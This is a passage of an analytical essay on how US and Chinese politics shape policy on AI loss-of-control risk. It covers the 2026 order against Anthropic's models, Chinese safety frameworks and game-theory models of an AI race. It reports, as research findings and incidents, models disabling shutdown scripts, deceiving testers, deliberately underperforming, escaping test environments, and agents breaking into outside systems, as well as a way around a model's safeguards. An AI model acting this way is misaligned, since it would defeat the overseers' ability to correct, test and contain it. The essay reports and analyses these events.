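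The one AI issue that clearly affected how people voted was where to build data centres. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and in South Carolina Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". EconoTimes reported a poll in which 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. People can object to a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or water without thinking about superintelligence. Blocking one may only move it to another state.

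If 86% of people favour independent safety standards but few will base their vote on the issue, Trump could agree to more than he has and probably lose little support. He also loses little by refusing. Investors and companies care about the details every day, so they tend to have more influence over policy than a large majority that is more concerned with everyday matters such as grocery prices.

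### Divisions within and between the parties

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. All of the increase came from people unlikely to support Trump. The Economist poll described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also shows a partisan gap in the same direction. Still, more than four in ten conservatives are worried, which is enough for an ambitious Republican to build support on the issue.

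Republican politicians have been divided over AI since at least 2025. One group wants to develop it quickly with light regulation. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, declared in August 2025 that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong, and that December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A second, populist group distrusts the technology companies and sees AI as a threat to workers, children and the powers of the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, later signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

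National security conservatives overlap with both groups. Harding wants to keep advanced chips from China and urges officials to distrust any AI guardrails that nobody can enforce or verify. These Republicans might support a strict agreement with inspections but would attack a vague one for benefiting China.

Democrats are more willing than Republicans to regulate AI. Chris Van Hollen, a senator from Maryland, said in September 2026 that "we need to pump the brakes" until rules exist, and he wants compulsory safeguards and testing. But the party is not united either. Leading the Future runs a Democratic arm, which suggests that there are Democrats it wants to support.

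Only some of these politicians talk about loss of control specifically. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing before release. The bill lists loss of control among the dangers to test for. At a House hearing on China and AI in June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that everyone would have to contend with. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, has warned that superintelligent AI could take control from people.

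Members of Congress can question officials and write domestic rules, but they cannot put a subject on a summit agenda. If a president signed a treaty limiting AI, it would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. With the Senate divided as it is today, that would require many Republican votes, which a Republican president could win more easily than a Democratic one.

### Official doctrine

Trump's remark that "Whoever wins with AI wins" describes the administration's aim fairly well. Michael Kratsios, who set the limits on diplomacy, accepts dialogue with China only if it never moves toward global governance. The administration has applied the same rule to the G20.

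This doctrine still allows domestic action. By July 2026 the administration and American companies were discussing voluntary safety standards for new models, and members of Congress were discussing compulsory ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials were also considering restricting American firms' use of freely available Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

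Kratsios's rule and Harding's test make it hard to agree on a meaningful limit on AI. Harding does not trust promises that nobody can check, while Kratsios opposes the kind of international body that usually checks them. An agreement could satisfy both men if the United States and China inspected each other without a third party. But American companies would have to let Chinese inspectors examine their most valuable work, which neither man seems likely to welcome.

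### The order against Anthropic's models

The administration's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is the best evidence of what it will do when it thinks an AI model is dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with hacking and some biological research. It offered a related, more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5, to a smaller group.

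Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. The administration had asked for Amazon's opinion, and Jassy had no obvious motive to damage Anthropic, since Amazon is an investor in it. By Friday morning Scott Bessent was discussing the model with Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, including in tense calls with Amodei.

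Anthropic didn't withdraw it, and at 5:21 that afternoon it received an order under export control law. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

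Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed the order concerned a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt all new frontier models. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

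The government let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. The main change was an extra safeguard that blocks some cybersecurity requests and passes them to a weaker model (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). Anthropic also agreed to look actively for security risks and deal with them, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reported by DW. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), although nobody had questioned the model's alignment in the sense researchers use.

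A Washington Examiner report of 21 July misleadingly said that the administration had recently pressured Anthropic to disable the two models after "a hacking incident linked to China". Officials had tried persuasion first, but they then issued a legal order in June. The Chinese link is also less certain than the report suggests. The Examiner's earlier report, *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, attributed the order only "partly" to suspicions that people in China had gained access. Anthropic's statement mentions no such incident, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the order to tests by Amazon's researchers.

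#### A security measure or a punishment?

The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to supply a version of its model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This led some observers to suspect a grudge, a possibility raised in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026). More than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse the order, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026).

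A grudge may have made officials quicker to act, but it does not explain the whole episode. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the government lifted the order within three weeks. The government also made OpenAI show it three new models before their wider release in July, although OpenAI's president was funding the campaign against regulation. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) describes the growing criticism of this policy toward both companies. The simplest explanation is that officials were frightened by what these models could do for hackers and had no settled procedure for responding.

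### How far economic interest explains American policy

The order against Anthropic suggests that economic interest alone does not decide the administration's policy, because that interest would lead it to avoid slowing a leading AI company. The company said hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model, and officials acted before they had shown that anyone had used it to do harm. The administration's proposal to China for an alert channel is weaker evidence, because sending warnings costs companies almost nothing.

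Even so, the order cost the wider economy little, because it affected two models from one company for less than three weeks and customers could still use older Claude models or a competitor's. A lasting limit on all frontier models would threaten the investment and share prices that Furman describes. Economic interest therefore helps explain why the administration rejects broad limits on AI, but it does not stop officials from taking a narrow measure against a specific danger.

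In June, the danger was that a model might help hackers, perhaps Chinese ones. That danger was easy to describe, and officials already had a law they could use without asking any other government. Their remedy, sending risky requests to a weaker model, also suited the danger because it restricts what users can get from Fable. It would not stop a system from deceiving Anthropic's engineers or copying itself from the company's computers.

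Loss of control can also appear as a specific threat, as it did in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials could treat such a case only as a cyberattack and have the security flaws fixed without asking why the agents acted that way. Tests before release could help answer that question, but only if testers check for deception and escape attempts as well as hacking skill.

Bessent is the official most likely to connect the two problems, because he took part in the June decision about Fable and negotiates with China on AI safety.

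## Political and economic pressures in China

Xi Jinping does not have to worry about voters, campaign donors or opposition senators, and he can make Chinese companies change their plans more easily than an American president can with American ones. But the Communist Party justifies its rule partly by growth and public order, and its leaders want AI to support both. They also want to stop depending on American technology. Chinese officials talk about keeping AI under human control more readily than Trump administration officials do, though they use "control" to mean several different things.

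### What officials mean by "controllable"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who speaks of AI *anquan* may be thinking of a faulty model, a hacker or a threat to the state. "Controllable" also has several meanings. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, wrote that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

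Xi used the word "controllable" in two ways at an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior officials. It was the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi asked for "autonomously controllable" AI hardware and software, meaning technology that no foreign government can cut off. Later he spoke of "unprecedented risks" and told officials to ensure AI's "safety, reliability, and controllability". This second use could cover the risk of a system escaping its operators, but it could equally refer to a system that leaks data.

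Control of political content is the oldest concern and has the most legal force. In 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, told companies to guard against AI output that "violates core Socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. If a user entered forbidden requests three times in a row, or five times in a day, the company had to suspend the account. In the same requirements, TC260 told companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote both passages in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*.

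*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Chinese Communist Party's control. The party wants to supervise everything important, so it has no need to separate these two dangers neatly. However, Xi seems fairly relaxed about AI's effect on censorship. Translators at Georgetown University concluded from Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) that he sees AI more as a help than as a threat to the party's control of the Chinese internet.

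### Loss of control in official texts

Chinese officials have used the word *shikong* ("out of control") about AI more often since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces much of this change.

| Date | Text | On AI escaping human control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
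| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Only the general word "controllability" |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan for 2026–2030 | Early warning and emergency response, but no runaway AI |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" listed as a security risk |
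| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Models that refuse to shut down, deceive testers and break into real systems |

TC260 issues the frameworks under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. The second framework proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said the aim was to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

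The frameworks are not binding. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the second, and expected political content to remain the main concern of China's binding rules. But they noted that TC260 had drafted a plan for technical standards only four months after the first framework, and that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within the year.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete than the two earlier versions. It describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script so they could carry on with a task. Other models noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environments and into outside systems to get better scores. The framework attributes such behaviour partly to insufficient alignment during training, as Western safety researchers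 would. It also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

The text still uses "control" in other senses. Its list of AI safety risks includes the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off chips and software. It also calls innovation and development the "first priority" and puts preventing loss of control last among five governing principles. The order may not be a ranking, but officials in Chinese ministries are unlikely to conclude from the text that development should wait.

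The five-year plan carries far more authority than the frameworks and is much vaguer about danger. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, found 30 mentions of AI in the plan and more detail on safety than in any earlier one. The only specific risks it found there were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. A provincial official who read the plan to learn what the central government will hold him responsible for would find nothing about models that resist being switched off.

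China has no comprehensive AI law either. In March, Concordia AI thought one was unlikely soon and expected officials to keep adding clauses on AI to existing laws. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, took effect in November 2025. Its Georgetown translators doubted that officials could enforce the stricter parts, given "cutthroat competition" among Chinese companies. The May 2026 guidelines go further on agents. Developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Developers may hire outsiders to assess safety, but Chinese regulators, unlike Anthropic, have not proposed independent monitors inside the companies.

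### Who takes the concern to the leadership

Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture at the Politburo's session in April 2025. Three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. He may have given the Politburo the same warning, but Xinhua's summary of the session covers only Xi's remarks. Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety with Chinese officials in private during the Shanghai conference.

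Some establishment figures in China share the concern about losing control of AI, and they would be hard to dismiss as followers of a Western fashion. One is Fang Binxing, the computer scientist best known for designing the country's internet censorship system. He wrote in 2020 that if AI systems came to defend a "right to survive", they might fight human beings, with disastrous results.

In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. It grew out of the work of prominent AI experts, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) think it still faces substantial obstacles in China (*How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). Its founders put "development" in the name, which makes it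 easier for Chinese officials to support but commits it to both safety and development, two goals that may conflict.

A month before that launch, Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven men on the party's top committee, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI. So a leader at the highest level had voiced the worry before Zheng's lecture, at least when speaking to foreigners.

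Ministries take up the parts of AI risk that match their own work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a think tank under the industry ministry added self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its safety tests in February 2026. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, wants several departments to prepare for AI emergencies together and hold regular drills. His proposal is perhaps the most useful of these for managing loss of control, because officials who had practised for an emergency would know whom to call when a real alert came from Washington.

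Some of these people also have a commercial interest in the issue. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned at the political meetings of March 2026 that AI could escape human control. He also recommended using AI for cyber defence.

Around the end of 2025, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across most tasks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the think tank still ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because loss of control seemed unlikely in the near term. Many Western officials would have agreed. The think tank made this judgement before the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, and Framework 3.0 suggests that at least the regulator's experts have since become more worried.

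### What is known of Xi's own view

At a Politburo session on future technologies in January 2026, Xi spoke about technology running out of control, and state media afterwards mentioned AI specifically, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*. In July he attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time and gave the main speech. Arcesati considers the speech his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. She also pointed out that outsiders usually see only summaries of his remarks to the Politburo, whereas this was a whole speech addressed to both China and the world.

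In the speech, which Xinhua published as *Full text* (Xi, 2026), Xi asked four questions, the first being "How to get along with thinking machines?" The others concerned security when algorithms take part in decisions, the ethical problems of the technology and the widening gap in access to it. Two months later, Framework 3.0 stated the aim of finding the right answers to these four questions. This is how a leader's interest spreads through the Chinese bureaucracy. Such repetition also makes the official texts less independent as evidence, because people who repeat Xi's phrases may only be showing that they heard him.

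Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, wrote in the same DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety for the end of a speech or mention it in a list. But she wrote that Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai and had discussed it at some length at a science conference a few days earlier.

Arcesati was more cautious about what he meant, and did not think the speech showed whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI as safety researchers understand it. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay that took human control to include preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Someone with that view may worry about people relying too much on machines without expecting a machine to escape and kill anyone.

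A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026) made a similar judgement, saying that before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, Chinese leaders had identified AI safety as something to think through but had not made up their minds about it. Xi's remarks since then, including those to Trump, show that he considers human control worth raising with a rival, but not how likely he thinks people are to lose it or what he would give up to prevent that.

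### Growth and the factories

Most of the five-year plan's content on AI concerns how to use it. The plan builds on AI Plus, an August 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy. China's chief economic planner expects output from AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) by 2030. Sheehan and Singer write that the government hopes AI will help with falling prices and an ageing population. Arcesati warned in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that committing so fully to AI might not bring the hoped-for benefits.

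These plans depend less on the most powerful models than American plans do. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that China's advantage lay in its many factories and cost-conscious business owners. If AI raises the share of usable goods from a production line by one percentage point, the factory's profit rises at once. Asia Times (2026) reported that he expected the companies that install such AI systems and retrain workers to earn more than those that build the models.

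If Zhu is right, China could accept a limit on frontier models and still get most of what it wants from AI, since uses such as detecting faulty screws in a factory do not require superintelligence. The five-year plan is also cautious about AGI. It mentions only "exploring pathways" towards it, and the Chinese term can also mean less ambitious general-purpose AI. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 Politburo session noted that the government had preferred to widen access to computing power and data rather than back a few AGI champions.

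Provincial and city leaders have their own reasons to encourage AI development. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, six provincial-level governments, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, had policies on AGI or large models. These mainly promoted development but also covered safety testing. A mayor who attracts an AI company can show his superiors jobs and tax revenue within a year or two, but he has nothing to show them for the company's careful testing of its models for deception.

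The central government already thinks that some of this building has gone too far. Framework 2.0 criticised the "disorderly construction" of computing infrastructure for using up electricity, land and water. The objection was to waste, but restraining local data centres to save electricity would still give the government some experience in controlling them.

Unemployment is a more immediate worry for the Chinese Communist Party than loss of control of AI. The five-year plan mentions unemployment repeatedly and includes promises to monitor AI's effect on jobs and retrain workers. Both dangers eventually threaten public order, but laid-off workers can protest this year.

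### Whether being behind makes restraint cheaper

China is short of the computing power that frontier models need, partly because of American export controls. In 2019 the United States stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines, and in October 2022 it banned exports of Nvidia's high-end AI chips to China. Asia Times reported that Chinese companies have since brought in Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies and trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC are also expanding their advanced production, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

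Chinese models are nevertheless close to the best American ones. Fudan University cites Stanford University figures showing that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on a popular ranking in March 2026, even though private AI investment in the United States was about 23 times as large. Chinese companies make up for scarce chips with more efficient designs, such as models that send each request to a small group of specialised parts and leave the rest idle. American officials also accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American ones. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the chip shortage was real but that Chinese companies were adapting to it.

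Whether a limit would suit China depends on what the two governments limited. If they banned training models beyond a level of ability that American companies have almost reached, the Americans would have to stop first, which would give Chinese companies time to catch up. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that the best Chinese models were only months behind, so China would not have this advantage for long.

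If the United States and China agreed to stop building large AI data centres, China would be stuck with its shortage of computing power. Xi would have to explain to his officials why he had accepted this after telling them in April 2025 to "win superiority" in AI. A pause in new frontier models would be easier for China to accept than this, because Chinese companies could use the time to produce more chips. Domestic companies already supplied over 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. American officials might refuse a pause that China would accept, because it would give Chinese chipmakers that time.

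Catching up with American AI may have made the danger of losing control seem more real to Chinese officials. Lu argues that when Chinese models were well behind, officials treated the safety of the most powerful models as other countries' problem and instead regulated how companies used AI. China now has such models of its own. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese officials could no longer regard escaping models as only an American problem.

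### Safety talk as containment

Many Chinese commentators think that American talk of AI safety is meant to hold China back. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted before the September summit that the United States would use the talks to promote global rules that put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. He expected "toothless" clauses on risk and no concessions on access to technology, Asia Times reported.

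American officials and companies have supplied much of the evidence for this suspicion. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a paper on how Chinese companies might use gaps in export controls to catch up. Fudan University presented it as a call for measures to slow China's AI. In September, when Anthropic called for AI development to slow down everywhere, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the proposal as a "Cold War" tactic. Bessent had also said he wanted to put "U.S. values" into AI rules and then "roll those out to the world".

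Chinese experts have used the same kind of evidence as Anthropic despite suspicion of the company's motives. In September, while Global Times was attacking Anthropic, Framework 3.0 cited industry reports of models that resisted shutdown and deceived testers. An official can believe a laboratory result and still distrust someone who uses it to recommend a policy. The distrust matters more for diplomacy, since Chinese negotiators will look for a hidden advantage in any limit that Americans propose.

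### AI governance as a way to win partners

China also wants other countries to use its AI and accept its leadership in writing the rules. Most of the 28 countries it formed partnerships with at the July conference were from the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. Xi called for a "symphony of global cooperation" in his speech there (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). The organisers also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai.

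Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to get developing countries to adopt Chinese technology. Countries that cannot afford the best American models, or that dislike following rules they did not help to write, have reason to join. She wants to see broader membership before calling it a success, because China's earlier attempts to set up bodies for governing technology did not do very well.

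These partners mainly want access to AI. A government without a frontier company gains little from making loss of control its main request, as in Africa, where national AI strategies put development first. China can therefore satisfy its partners with models, training and a role in discussions, without offering to limit its own laboratories. However, the wish to lead gives Chinese officials one reason to raise the danger. Lu thinks China cannot lead credibly without engaging with concerns that many countries share, and more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state have called for binding limits on AI.

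The offer relies on open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. The Chinese government uses open source and "inclusive AI" to argue for its version of global governance, according to *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026). Open-weight models also have advantages for safety. Hugging Face used a Chinese one to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because more restricted American models proved less useful.

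Nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have copied it. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. In Shanghai, Xi nevertheless repeated China's commitment to open source. This is probably the clearest conflict between his policies and his statements on human control. If China gave up open models, it would lose foreign users and the goodwill of its new partners.

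### What the Chinese public and experts think

In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of respondents in China thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese sample came from an online panel whose members are more urban and better educated than the general population, so they may have gained more from technology than most people in China. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise something the Communist Party promotes. The question did not cover loss of control, which people may fear even if they find AI useful on balance.

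A poll like this matters less to Xi than a similar one would to a senator, but he still cares somewhat about public opinion. If people mostly like AI, they put little pressure on him to slow it down. They might resent losing a service they enjoy over a danger that the state press calls American fearmongering.

The evidence on experts' views is also limited. For their 2024 study, Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment" and collected public statements by senior scientists and officials. For instance, computer scientists at Peking University had written that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. The study shows that respected people in China hold these views and can publish them. But Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to find out how many experts disagreed. They described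 scholars with existential concerns as an influential minority.

Censorship makes such collections hard to interpret, because they may overstate or understate experts' concern. Before Xi took up the subject, experts who wrote about runaway AI were probably saying what they believed. Now that he mentions it in speeches, writing about it is also a way to please superiors or win a grant. Experts who think the party is developing AI recklessly have much less freedom to say so.

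### Sincere or tactical

Sheehan and Singer think the regulator's concern is largely genuine. They point out that officials released Framework 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, an event for a domestic audience, when they could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. The officials took a different initiative to the UN, on helping other countries adopt AI. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), officials released Framework 3.0 at the opening of the same annual event, so its release ten days before Xi met Trump was probably a coincidence. The choice of a domestic event for both releases suggests that the frameworks were not mainly propaganda for foreigners.

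Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, is more sceptical. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, he agrees that the two countries will eventually have to cooperate on dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons, but he considers China's willingness to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety "low". He is assessing China's promises to other countries, whereas Sheehan and Singer discuss what Chinese experts believe and do at home. The party may well fear runaway AI and be ready to regulate it strictly inside China, yet still refuse to let foreigners verify its compliance with an agreement.

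China's recent behaviour is consistent with sincere concern about losing control of AI, but also with other motives. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that the developer of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 released it in stages and that Moonshot limited what Kimi could do for hackers. Concern about misuse alone could explain both steps. China also had new export controls on AI by late October. In July, when such restrictions were only rumoured, Arcesati could not tell whether the motive was concern about misaligned models or fear of losing valuable technology. Keeping a model's weights private because it had deceived its testers would be much better evidence of sincerity, since China would lose some of the foreign users it is trying to win.

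## How rivalry makes a shared danger hard to discuss

Trump and Xi share an interest in preventing an AI system from escaping human control and killing everyone, and people in both countries have recognised this for years. Wasil and Durgin collected joint statements from 2023 and 2024 in which Chinese and Western scientists warned of catastrophe from "misuse and loss of control" and asked for red lines beyond which an AI system must be shut down. Yet by late 2026 the two governments had not agreed on any limit to what companies may build. They had agreed to exchange views, to warn each other of incidents and, according to the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

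Rivalry makes the danger hard to discuss partly because neither country's leader can remove it alone. A president who restrains his own country's AI companies still faces whatever the other country builds, and his country may fall behind.

### A two-country model

Suppose two countries each choose either to race towards more powerful AI or to hold back. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show what each outcome is worth to a country, excluding the risk of catastrophe.

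| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 |
| Race | 10 | 5 |

Now suppose there could be a catastrophe in which each country would lose 100. Its probability is p if one country races, q if both race, and zero if both hold back. Racing alone is then worth 10 − 100p, holding back while the other country races is worth −100p, and racing together is worth 5 − 100q.

| Chance of catastrophe | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Best choice |
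|---|---|---|---|
| p = 3%, q = 6% | Hold back 6, race 7 | Hold back −3, race −1 | Race |
| p = 5%, q = 8% | Hold back 6, race 5 | Hold back −5, race −3 | Do what the rival does |
| p = 5%, q = 12% | Hold back 6, race 5 | Hold back −5, race −7 | Hold back |

When the risks are lowest, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get −1 each, when they could have had 6 each if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes that the AI race fits this description, but says the same reasoning is behind the common claim that if "we" don't build powerful AI, "they" will.

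When the risk is in the middle range, each country wants to hold back only if the other does. It should do so only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. This is a trust dilemma, and talks can help most here because each leader needs only a reason to believe the other. When the risk is highest, both countries would hold back even without an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone doesn't help because each side gains by breaking it, but an agreement with checks and penalties could still leave both better off.

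Dario Amodei of Anthropic reasons like someone in the trust dilemma. On 6 December 2026 he wrote that the United States should pause AI development only if China did too. He called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that the pause would also have to be verifiable.

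### What leaders believe about the danger

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in the table are only two percentage points apart, and experts disagree by far more than that. So two leaders could read the same reports and reach different conclusions about which dilemma they are in.

Suppose an American president believes the lowest risk estimates and a Chinese president believes the middle ones. The American races whatever China does, and the Chinese president expects this and races too, so persuading only one leader is not enough to stop the race. If the Chinese president believes the highest estimates, he holds back even if the American races. The American then gets 7 by his own reckoning, more than the 6 he would get if both held back. The more frightened leader does worse, so he has a reason to hide his fear. The same would happen with the countries reversed.

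Against a rival who is certain to race, a country's choice also depends more on how much its own racing would add to the risk than on how large the risk already is. With p at 20% and q at 24%, racing is still slightly better against a racer (−19 against −20), even though the chance of catastrophe is very high. However, the country needs far less trust in its rival to hold back, and should do so if it sees even a 6% chance that the rival will too.

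*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case of this reasoning, in which waiting does nothing to lower the chance of catastrophe. The severity of the catastrophe then has no effect on the decision to race. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that refrains from attacking can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. The assumption that waiting doesn't lower the risk seems too strong for the United States and China. They have most of the companies that could build an AI capable of escaping human control, so if either country stopped, there would be considerably fewer chances for one to escape.

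*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, gives a simple test for whether two countries racing to build AGI are in a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, the first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c, the shared cost of the added risk. For example, if coming first is worth 100 more than coming second and x is 30%, the gain is 20. If both countries think the cost is above 20, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual racing.

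Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, measure the cost of losing control against the value of winning safely. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equally strong countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence can be built, their formulas give these results:

- Both race if losing control would cost less than about 1.6 times the value of winning.
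- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

Human extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Under the model, then, leaders who believed the risk was 15% would already have stopped. They have not, which suggests that they think the risk is much lower or that they care more about something outside the model. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control as harmful, and cite the Bletchley declaration and the new AI safety institutes. But leaders dropped the danger from the texts of the next summits, so the trend is less steady than Roussel and colleagues suggest.

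### What the model leaves out

The payoffs are guesses, and changing them changes the thresholds. If a catastrophe counted as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, a country with a cautious rival would prefer to hold back too once p passed 0.4%, rather than 4%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason why governments may be less willing to hold back. They care about their strength relative to a rival, and they see strategic defeat as an immediate threat and misaligned AI as a later problem.

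Real leaders also choose more than once, and can change course when a rival does. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds and find that caution is easier to sustain if it brings benefits in the meantime, such as income from ordinary AI products. Two countries can also agree that each will hold back as long as the other does, but the threat to resume racing deters cheating only if they can detect it.

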